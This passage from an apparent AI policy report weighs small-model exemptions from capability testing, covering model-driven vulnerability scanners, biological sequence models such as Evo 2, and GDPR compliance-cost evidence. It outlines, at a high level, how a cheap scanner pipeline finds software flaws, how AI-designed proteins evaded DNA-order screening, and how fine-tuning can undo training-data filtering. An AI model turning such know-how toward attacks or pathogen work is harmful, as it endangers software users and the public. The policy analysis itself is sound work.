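AISLE responded to the objection about whole files by building a program that narrows down where to look. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model first writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. In a second request, it uses the briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code, and decides in a final request whether to keep it.

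Fort tried this on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. The table compares three open-weight models' results with those from his earlier test, in which he showed them only the function.

| Model | Function only: found the flaw | Function only: passed the repaired code | Scanner, whole file: found the flaw | Scanner, whole file: passed the repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
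| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The scanner stopped gpt-oss-20b from raising this false alarm but also led to one missed detection. Three runs per model is a very small sample, and a model could pass the test on the repaired file while still raising false alarms about other parts of the file.

AISLE then ran the scanner on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. After ten hours, it had flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. Fort used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, and some turned out to be real and previously unreported. A FreeBSD developer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another that seemed to be 26 years old. The three open-weight models in the table also found this second flaw when Fort tested them on the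 same file. He spent less than $100 on model use for the whole project, not counting labor.

This is better evidence than the April test because nobody had told the model where the new flaws were, but it covers only the easier part of the problem. Fort doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and he expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's commercial system has found.

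Other researchers have had similar success with open-weight models. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes using DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pre-training compute was just under the EU's threshold, to look for a flaw that Mythos had reported in a widely used encryption library. It reports that finding the flaw cost $1.39. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system that found five previously unreported flaws in four open-source projects. Its developers fine-tuned open-weight models for the task, and results were substantially worse with general-purpose ones.

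In a forum exchange about the AISLE tests, a critic with a background in security testing told Fort that his method was flawed because the small models had received hints and the scanner had rediscovered only the simpler of the two flaws. Fort responded with AISLE's record on curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. Mythos had found one minor flaw in curl, and AISLE then found six that Mythos had missed. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fort concluded that Mythos is not much better at finding unknown flaws than cheaper models that specialists have fine-tuned and built into a good system.

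The curl result is impressive, but it doesn't answer the critic's point about small models, because AISLE's commercial system uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's, and a team of experts has spent more than a year building it. The result shows how much a good system can add to models that anyone can buy or download. Both companies have a commercial interest in this debate. AISLE sells a system that it says matters more than the model inside it, and Semgrep recommends filtering code before passing it to a model, which is part of what its own products do.

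### From finding a flaw to building an attack

Fort says in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws but not at writing exploits. In April he had asked the cheaper models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible general answers, but none found Mythos's way around the main obstacle. Some suggested alternatives, but nobody built or ran them.

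Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also distinguishes building exploits from finding flaws. It combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Its conclusion about finding flaws was less certain. Companies with access to Mythos reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may have come from more searching.

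In July, the best open-weight models were still far behind the most capable models at building exploits. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it built no exploit that could take control of the target program, whereas the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

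Kimi K3 is one of the largest open-weight models, so smaller ones would probably have done worse. The July results on building attacks therefore support the claim by the exemption's defenders that new dangers appear first in the largest models.

The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters for regulation. Fort points out that a defender who finds a flaw can repair it without knowing how to exploit it, while an attacker must both find and exploit it. A cheap model that only finds flaws may therefore help defenders more than attackers. This is less reassuring when the attacker is an expert who can already write exploits and mainly needs new flaws, or when nobody maintains the faulty software.

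### Small models from large developers

The models in AISLE's April test needed little compute to run, but most of their developers were not small. The table gives estimates for the five models with enough public information.

| Model | Developer | Parameters used per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 3.6 billion | about 4 × 10^23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5.1 billion | about 3.7 × 10^24 |
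| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 32 billion | about 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 37 billion | about 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 32 billion | about 7 × 10^24 |

The estimates for OpenAI's models are based on chip time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips and the smaller one almost ten times fewer. At the speed the European Commission assumes for that chip, 2.1 million hours comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If OpenAI used lower-precision arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast, the figure could be twice as high, which is still below 10^25. The figures for Kimi K2 and Qwen3 come from the 6ND formula, with 15.5 trillion and 36 trillion training tokens respectively.

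The other three models came from Google (Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and the French company Mistral (Codestral). Google would have had to train Gemma 4 31B on about 54 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

All five models in the table are below the EU's threshold and far below California's. As with the two Llama models in the previous section, smaller models did not always take less compute to train. OpenAI used more compute to train gpt-oss-120b than Moonshot used for Kimi K2, although gpt-oss-120b uses less than a sixth as many parameters per token. OpenAI also trained both gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning methods similar to those behind o3, a much more expensive model. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a startup could rent the chips to train gpt-oss-120b for about $3.8 million, but it would not have OpenAI's research.

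These results therefore show that OpenAI, like Alibaba, has models below the EU's threshold that people could use to find security flaws, but not that a startup or a university group could train a model this good at it.

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to make it as good at hacking as possible, as an attacker might. It concluded that even this version did not reach the level it classes as "High" capability. Test results from CAISI, a US government institute, are consistent with that conclusion. CAISI reports that gpt-oss scored 42% on a set of attacks against websites with known flaws and 50% on hacking puzzles, about two-thirds of GPT-5's score on each. It scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the puzzles.

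Anyone, including a small developer, can download gpt-oss-120b and put it inside a scanner like AISLE's without using any more training compute. Even a universal testing duty wouldn't necessarily cover the scanner, because it isn't a new model. The original developer's tests would have to include good tools and plenty of inference compute to show what such a combination can do.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

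Moonshot, by contrast, is a fairly small developer with a very large model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) still describes it as a startup, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says it uses 104 billion of them on each token. At that size, pre-training passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used roughly that many for the much smaller Kimi K2, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. Reaching California's would take about 160 trillion tokens.

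In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

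Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model could still solve more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and mainly changed the later stages of training, adding much more reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler prefer, would have given both models the same figure. A regulator who had tested Kimi K3 in July and found it weak at building exploits would also have had to test the new version.

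Moonshot's comparison with a rival is a bigger problem for the exemption. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than the released Kimi model. DeepSeek pre-trained the previous Flash model with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If V4.1-Flash took a similar amount, a model trained with a quarter of the EU's compute threshold was better at exploiting flaws than one that was probably above it. This is one company's private test, and its tasks may be easier than those Kimi K3 failed completely in July. But the result suggests that the gap in building attacks, which was the best evidence for the exemption in the July tests, may have lasted only a few months.

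## Biological models that fall below general thresholds

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and they are the hardest case for the exemption. Evo 2, one of the largest, was trained with less than a quarter of the compute set as the EU's threshold. Most biological models are harmless, and many are useful in medicine, but a 2025 index rated about a quarter of the leading ones as a high concern for misuse. Universities and research institutes, which are among the developers the exemption is meant to protect, build most of them.

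### How a model learns from DNA

DNA is a long chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four types, written A, C, G and T. As *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains, Evo 2 learns to predict the next nucleotide in a sequence, just as a language model learns to predict the next word. Evolution tends to remove sequences that don't work, so a model that learns which sequences are common in nature also learns something about which ones work. If the model assigns a gene a much lower probability after a mutation, the mutation is more likely to be harmful. The model can also write new DNA by continuing a sequence. Protein language models do the same with amino acids, the units that make up proteins. More specialized models predict a single property, such as the shape a protein folds into.

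A general-purpose language model learns biology as a by-product of training on text about many subjects, so its knowledge of viruses tends to grow with its training compute. Developers of biological models can instead aim for one ability from the start. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EVEScape, a model built to predict which mutations help a virus evade the immune system. Vaccine designers need such predictions, which could also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

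Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose language models. It concludes that progress depends more on the amount and quality of biological data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. Available estimates of training compute for biological models range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the best specialized protein models use about a tenth as much compute as the best protein language models. But NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks.

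### The compute behind Evo 2 and ESM3

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025. It built the model with the chip maker Nvidia and researchers from three universities, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The largest version has 40.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single nucleotide. The 6ND formula gives its training compute:

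6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues give the same figure in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. That figure is 22% of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's.

The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, has a reported training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. It has 98 billion parameters and a listed 771 billion training tokens. The standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the reported figure, probably because the model went through much of the data more than once.

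### What biological models have done so far

Evo 2 can predict which mutations in a human gene are likely to cause disease, including mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without any training on that task. It can also write DNA on the scale of a whole genome. Brixi and colleagues gave it the beginning of the genome of a very simple bacterium and had it write the rest. Nearly 70% of the genes in the result resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the earlier Evo 1. Computer checks like these can't establish whether such a bacterium would live.

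Laboratory results are stronger evidence. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers used versions of Evo 1 to design new genes that worked. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that another group used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The group made the viruses, which infected and killed *E. coli*. Bacteriophages don't infect people, but Hanke and colleagues say the work raised concerns that a similar approach could produce small viruses capable of causing a pandemic.

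Biological models can also weaken a safeguard. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed variants of harmful proteins could get past this software. The finding is less alarming because developers could patch the software, and the variants tested in a laboratory were not active enough to function like the original proteins.

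Progress has also been uneven. The experts NTI consulted in spring 2026 saw continued refinement rather than a fundamental shift, and large biological models were still poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. In their tests, the model predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the effects measured in laboratories. When the developers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were close to random.

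These tests show that a capability evaluation can be cheap, since they needed only a computer and existing data. They also show that compute is a poor measure of danger in biology. Evo 2 took more compute than any other biological model in Brixi and colleagues' comparison, yet it is nearly useless for designing human viruses. A much smaller model could be better at this if its developer trained it on the right data.

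EvolutionaryScale took a similar precaution with the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the company removed sequences from viruses and from the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most strictly. It did not release the weights of the largest version.

But filtering gives limited protection once a model's weights are public, because someone else can fine-tune the model on the missing data. Brixi and colleagues acknowledge that further training might get around the filtering. Hanke and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on viral data improved open-weight models' performance on tasks relevant to misuse. A thorough test of Evo 2 would therefore include a copy fine-tuned on viral data, much as OpenAI tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for hacking before it released the original model.

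Few developers do even as much as Evo 2's did. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 1.4% of biological models other than frontier language models. Only 2.5% of all the models in its survey had a documented risk assessment before release, and most of those were frontier language models. Some developers give their own opinion of the risk in their papers. For instance, *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two protein models trained on sequences from human pathogens, but rates their risk much lower than that of a model like Evo because they analyze sequences instead of generating them. That assessment may well be right, but no law requires anyone else to check it.

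### The index of biological tools

The most systematic attempt to find the dangerous models is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. Their researchers divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties. They found about 1,100 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. They scored each tool on the capabilities that could help with misuse, its maturity and how easily people could get it, then combined the scores into an overall rating.

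| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red (action recommended) | 13 | 23% |
| Amber (consider action) | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The numbers of red and amber tools come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which says several of the red tools could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5% of the red tools, or 8 of the 13, were fully open source.

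That last figure needs some care because availability counts towards the rating, so an open tool is more likely to be rated red than an equally capable closed one. A better measure is the correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and its accessibility. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the index found none, which suggests that developers don't restrict access to their more dangerous tools.

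The ratings also appear to be expert judgements rather than test results. Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools, so a red rating is best read as a reason to test a tool. The 57 tools were among the most advanced in the field, so the share of dangerous tools among all 1,100 is probably much lower than 23%.

These numbers give the exemption some support, because most biological tools seem to pose little risk, but compute doesn't identify the exceptions. Zakaria says many biological tools need only modest compute and open data, and that controls designed for large language models may not cover them.

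### The 10^23 threshold

President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. The reports had to include the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute released Evo 2.

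The table compares five models with the biological threshold. The estimate for the smaller Evo 2 comes from the 6ND formula, and the others are from Brixi and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 40.3 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 times the threshold |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times |
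| xTrimo, largest version | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 6.5 billion | 9.4 × 10^22 | 6% below |
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 1.26 × 10^22 | about an eighth |

A threshold of 10^23 FLOP is clearly better than one of 10^25 or 10^26, which would miss all five. It still works rather badly. It would cover Evo 2 and ESM3, whose developers took precautions, but miss Evo 1, which researchers used to design working genes. It would also miss any small model trained on dangerous viruses.

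Lowering the threshold to 10^22 would cover Evo 1. But at the prices given earlier, a final training run of that size now costs only about $3,500 to $10,000, so the rule would affect small research groups and still miss models trained with less compute. The order was also addressed to companies, and may not have covered a university or a nonprofit like the Arc Institute.

No law in force by mid-2026 had replaced it. Hanke and colleagues wrote in June that there were no legally binding requirements to reduce the misuse of biological models. A 2024 US policy on dangerous pathogen research had recommended that institutions voluntarily review some computational models. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace that policy, but the new version had not appeared when Hanke and colleagues wrote. The compute thresholds in the state laws are far above Evo 2's training compute,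 and the framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill would not cover Evo 2 either.

### Whether the EU counts them as general-purpose

How the EU regulates a biological model depends first on whether the model is general-purpose. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 and ESM3 exceed the compute threshold, but they don't meet the second condition because they generate DNA and proteins.

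A model that passes this test still falls outside the rules if it performs only a narrow range of tasks, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A model that fails can still fall under them if it displays "significant generality", which the Commission has not defined. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives weather models as an example of what is likely to be out of scope. A model that predicts only how proteins fold seems similarly narrow.

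ESM3 is harder to classify because biologists can use it for many different tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 could count as a general-purpose model under Recital 98 of the AI Act. This explanatory passage treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data without human labels. The paper accepts that the Act is ambiguous about biological models.

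Counting ESM3 as a general-purpose model would change little by itself. Its training compute is about a tenth of the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, so its developer would have to test it for dangerous capabilities only if the Commission classified it as a systemic-risk model under Article 51. The Act also excludes models that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which could exempt much academic work even if the Commission considers the models general-purpose.

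### The need for experts and laboratories

A common reply is that biological models are dangerous only when used by people who already have a lot of expertise. Evo 2 produces a string of letters representing DNA, and someone still has to know what to ask for, judge whether the answer makes sense, obtain the DNA, and make a live virus from it in a laboratory. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* distinguishes language models, which help more people reach a known level of ability, from biological design tools, which raise the level that skilled people can reach.

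The evidence for this reply is fairly good. Leading language models did not significantly help the novices in the Active Site trial, and a DNA model would presumably have helped them even less. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research then available and found no immediate risk from either language models or biological tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) gives a similar, more recent assessment. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on the subject, said in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

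But the reply is about how many people could misuse a model, while premise 3 is about what the model can do. A tool that only a few hundred experts can use could still be very dangerous if one of them works for a state weapons program. Harvard's Belfer Center lists trained staff, equipment and laboratory testing among the remaining barriers to misuse, but judges that such physical barriers are weakening.

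General-purpose AI agents may reduce the need for expertise. An agent could choose a biological tool, run it, and explain the results to someone who couldn't have used it alone. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, warns that the combination may create risks that neither the agent nor the tool poses by itself. A compute threshold would at least cover the largest agents, so their developers could test them with the best open biological tools attached. This testing would catch some dangerous combinations without requiring anything of a university. It would not help if an expert used the tool directly, or if the agent was below the threshold.

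### Academic developers and biological risk

Universities produce the vast majority of the biological models that Epoch AI could find. Companies lead among the 72 models it considers most notable, but that group includes frontier language models such as GPT-5.2, so their lead overstates how much of the advanced biological work is commercial. Epoch AI also has little information about models that drug companies keep private.

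This puts the first and third premises of the exemption in conflict. Hanke and colleagues agree with the exemption's defenders that academic groups struggle to afford evaluations and safeguards. The standard virology question sets can't be used on a model that can't read English, and different biological models need different tests, some of which involve laboratory work with harmless stand-in organisms. But a model can be dangerous even if its developer can't afford to test it. A group with a small grant and a collection of viral sequences could build something more dangerous than Evo 2.

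Academic developers' openness, usually a point in their favor, makes the conflict worse because nobody can recall published weights. Guerra told Axios that she worries more about open-source biological tools and data, including those from academia and research institutes, than about the tools of drug companies, which already restrict access. University researchers still have a strong career incentive to publish their models.

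Testing every biological model would be a poor solution. Epoch AI's survey suggests that developers release hundreds of them a year, and most pose no substantial risk. Hanke and colleagues instead propose a review before training, which would weigh a model's risks against its benefits. Regardless of compute, the review would apply if the developer can reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability, such as making a virus more transmissible, or plans to train it on sensitive pathogen data. They would identify such data with a proposed scale of Biosecurity Data Levels from 0 to 4, and any data at level 1 or above would require a review.

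This approach suits biological models better than language models, because developers usually know what a biological model is for before they build it, and universities and funders already review proposals for risky laboratory experiments. A review before training could recommend leaving out some data, which is easy at that point but later requires retraining the model from scratch. Most academic groups would not have to do anything under this approach.

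The data condition is the more dependable of the two, because researchers can check a dataset against a list, whereas they may honestly disagree about what a model will be able to do. Both conditions would at first rely on the lead researcher to come forward, because Hanke and colleagues want reviews to start as voluntary. They acknowledge that a researcher who expects to lose time or funding because of a review may not mention that one is needed. Funders could catch some of these cases when they read grant applications, but many lack the expertise to do the review themselves.

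## Whether testing every model would entrench large companies

Testing every new model would probably stop many small developers from releasing models, but it would do much less to protect the companies at the frontier. Competing with OpenAI or Google already requires spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, so the cost of testing hardly affects who can try. An exemption can also distort competition, because it rewards developers who stay just below the threshold.

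### A simple model of entry

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn a profit of π before paying for any tests, and the tests have a fixed cost of F. The developer will release the model only if

π > F

If nobody has to test, developers release every model they expect to be profitable. A testing duty removes the models whose expected profit is less than the cost of testing, and these mostly come from the smallest developers. Suppose that, before testing costs, a hobbyist expects a profit of €5,000, a startup €600,000 and a large company €500 million. If testing costs €3,000, all three release their models. At €100,000, the hobbyist gives up. At €1 million, which is roughly The Future Society's estimate for complying with the EU's proposed rules at 10^25 FLOP, only the large company is left, and it may gain the customers the other two would have had.

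If every model had to be tested at the same fixed cost, a company that released 50 models would pay that cost 50 times. Large companies would still have an advantage because they could spread the cost of testing each model over more customers. A €1 million test would cost €0.10 per customer for a model with 10 million paying customers, but €1,000 per customer for a model with 1,000.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar model for smartphone apps, but adds that developers have to guess how much an app will earn before they build it, and often guess wrong. A higher fixed cost therefore stops some apps that would have become very popular, as well as many that would have failed. The earnings of AI models are probably just as hard to predict, so a testing requirement could prevent some valuable models along with the marginal ones.

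The model supports the exemption only if four things are true. The first is that testing costs are largely fixed. This is roughly right for any one test, but weak AI models need only the cheap tests, so a law that took this into account would cost most small developers much less than €1 million.

The cost of testing must also be large enough, relative to a small developer's budget, to change its decision. It usually is for hobbyists and university groups, which have little or no income from their models, but it was not for Inflection, which had $1.3 billion in funding. For ordinary small businesses, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), in a statement with 33 signatories from the European digital industry, put the cost of the AI Act at well over €300,000 for a firm of 50 people with a single AI-enabled product. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or as much as 17% on top of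 development costs. These sums would hurt a small firm, but they are for complying with the Act's rules generally, including legal work and changes to the product, and not for dangerous-capability tests specifically.

The third condition is that nobody subsidizes the tests, which depends on the government (see the next section). The last is that new firms could otherwise enter the market. If only a few companies can afford the chips, testing costs can't be what keeps the others out.

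### Website vendors after the EU's data protection law

No country has required capability evaluations for every model, so the best evidence comes from other laws. The closest parallel is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It applies to firms of any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

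In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the law affected companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be French, and recorded which vendors each site used. In the week after the law took effect, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4.

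The sites tended to drop small vendors and keep large ones. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares in percentage points. It ranges from near 0 for many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

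By the end of 2018, the concentration index for the whole market had returned to its original level. Advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. This is fairly weak evidence of a lasting advantage, though weak enforcement may explain some of the recovery. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to use small vendors again. The study also had no good comparison group, and the use of vendors had been growing before the law, which makes the later figures harder to interpret than the sudden drop in May.

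The market was also much less concentrated than the one for advanced AI. An index of 146 means that many vendors were competing, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. The large vendors gained mainly because customers chose them, not because small vendors couldn't afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they offered better products or seemed less of a legal risk.

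A testing law could favor large AI developers even if the government paid for everyone's tests. A bank choosing between two equally good models might pick Google's because the bank's lawyers trust Google to follow the rules. Public test results could reduce this advantage, since a startup could then show that its model had passed the same tests as Google's.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews research on the GDPR and concludes that its average costs were modest. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%, and one study estimated that overall production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. The review states with more confidence that the costs fell on small firms while large ones benefited. It recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's data protection law does. That supports exempting small firms, though India's law classifies the companies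 themselves and does not consider training compute.

### Apps that left the market or never entered it

The effect on smartphone apps was much larger. Janßen and colleagues collected data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

Many of the missing apps would presumably have been useless, but the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%. The entry model predicts this if developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps reduces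 users' benefit from the market by about a third in the long run.

Of 650 German app developers surveyed in October 2019, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Administrative burdens were the most common complaint, mentioned by 85% of them, while 48% mentioned additional costs. These answers may understate the problem, because the survey didn't include developers who had left the business.

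Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model today has a lot in common with an app developer in 2018. Both can make a product cheaply, many work alone, and most of their products earn very little. If a universal testing duty counted every fine-tuned version as a new model, thousands of models on Hugging Face could disappear for the same reasons the apps did. A test costing a few thousand dollars might be enough to remove most hobbyists' models.

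But compliance costs were only part of the reason for the fall in new apps. The GDPR also made it harder to earn money from users' data, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A capability test wouldn't reduce the revenue from a harmless model. There were also hardly any apps outside the law's reach to compare with, so some of the change may have had causes other than the GDPR.

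A fall in the number of apps also doesn't prove that large companies became harder to challenge. New apps released after the law had more users on average, which fits a market with fewer competitors, but many of those apps came from small developers. The study is strong evidence that compliance costs can reduce the number and variety of products, but weaker evidence that they entrench the biggest firms.

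### Chips and staff cost more than tests at the frontier

The usual reply to premise 5 is that the market for advanced AI is already closed to most firms. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) cites an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs more than $100 million, far more than most organizations can afford, so they adapt other companies' models instead.

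Today's largest training runs use about 10^27 FLOP. At the prices used earlier, the chips for the final run cost between $350 million and $1 billion. If testing cost $10 million, more than any estimate in the section on testing costs, it would add only 1% to 3% to the cost of the chips, which wouldn't stop a startup that can raise a billion dollars for them.

This reply is right about the frontier, but it does little to justify a universal testing duty. Companies at the frontier are above the compute threshold and would have to test their models anyway. A universal duty would change the rules only for models below the threshold, where developers spend less on chips and testing is a larger share of the cost. The reply does weaken the claim that large companies would become much safer from competition, because most of the developers who would drop out were never close to competing with OpenAI.

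Some small developers deterred by a testing requirement might otherwise have grown to compete with large companies. In a16z's interview *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller argues that startups drive innovation and that nearly all of today's most valuable technology companies were startups or did not exist 20 years ago. This is an exaggeration, since Amazon and Google were already publicly traded, but the general point is reasonable. A firm that will be large in ten years may now fit Appenzeller's description of many AI startups: seven people who know how to train models but know nothing about the law. He says that even writing an impact report would slow such a company down substantially.

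Among developers below the threshold, DeepSeek and Alibaba have posed the most direct competitive threat, and both could afford testing. Requiring tests of every model would not have driven either out of the market, though it might have delayed their releases.

### Whether testing helps small developers win trust

Another argument against premise 5 is that testing can help a small company sell its product. Customers often can't tell how good an AI product is before they buy it. Qian and colleagues give the example of DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and failed to deliver one. If customers can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, they may choose a famous brand. An independent test lets an unknown company show them how good its product is.

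Test results are more likely to help a developer win customers when they measure quality rather than dangerous capabilities. A law firm that wants to use a model to draft contracts wants to know how often it invents a court case, but probably doesn't care whether it can help grow a virus. Banks and governments may want evidence that a model is secure, but a developer could already pay for a test voluntarily if the result would bring in enough business.

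Even tests of quality may not make small firms more profitable. Qian and colleagues built a mathematical model of one large AI provider and two competing firms that fine-tune the provider's AI model for their own customers. Policies that made the two firms compete harder on quality, such as requiring truthful claims about their products, always left consumers better off. But they reduced the two firms' profits and increased the provider's, because the firms spent more on fine-tuning to keep up with each other. This shows that better information for customers can benefit a large provider more than the smaller firms that use its AI model. However, the analysis leaves out safety tests and new firms entering the market, so it offers little direct evidence about capability evaluations.

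### Testing base models on behalf of the firms that use them

Most small AI companies build on someone else's model, so they may benefit if the original developer has to test it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 small and medium-sized firms according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023), made this argument in the last days of the negotiations over the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy had proposed letting developers of base models regulate themselves, and the alliance objected in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* that this would shift responsibility for compliance to the small firms that use the models.

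The alliance wanted outside assessors to check the very large models. A small firm could then build on a checked model instead of having to investigate it alone with less information than the developer. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, said that companies adapting a model need good documentation from its developer to meet their own legal duties, but warned that the requirements on developers could become too burdensome.

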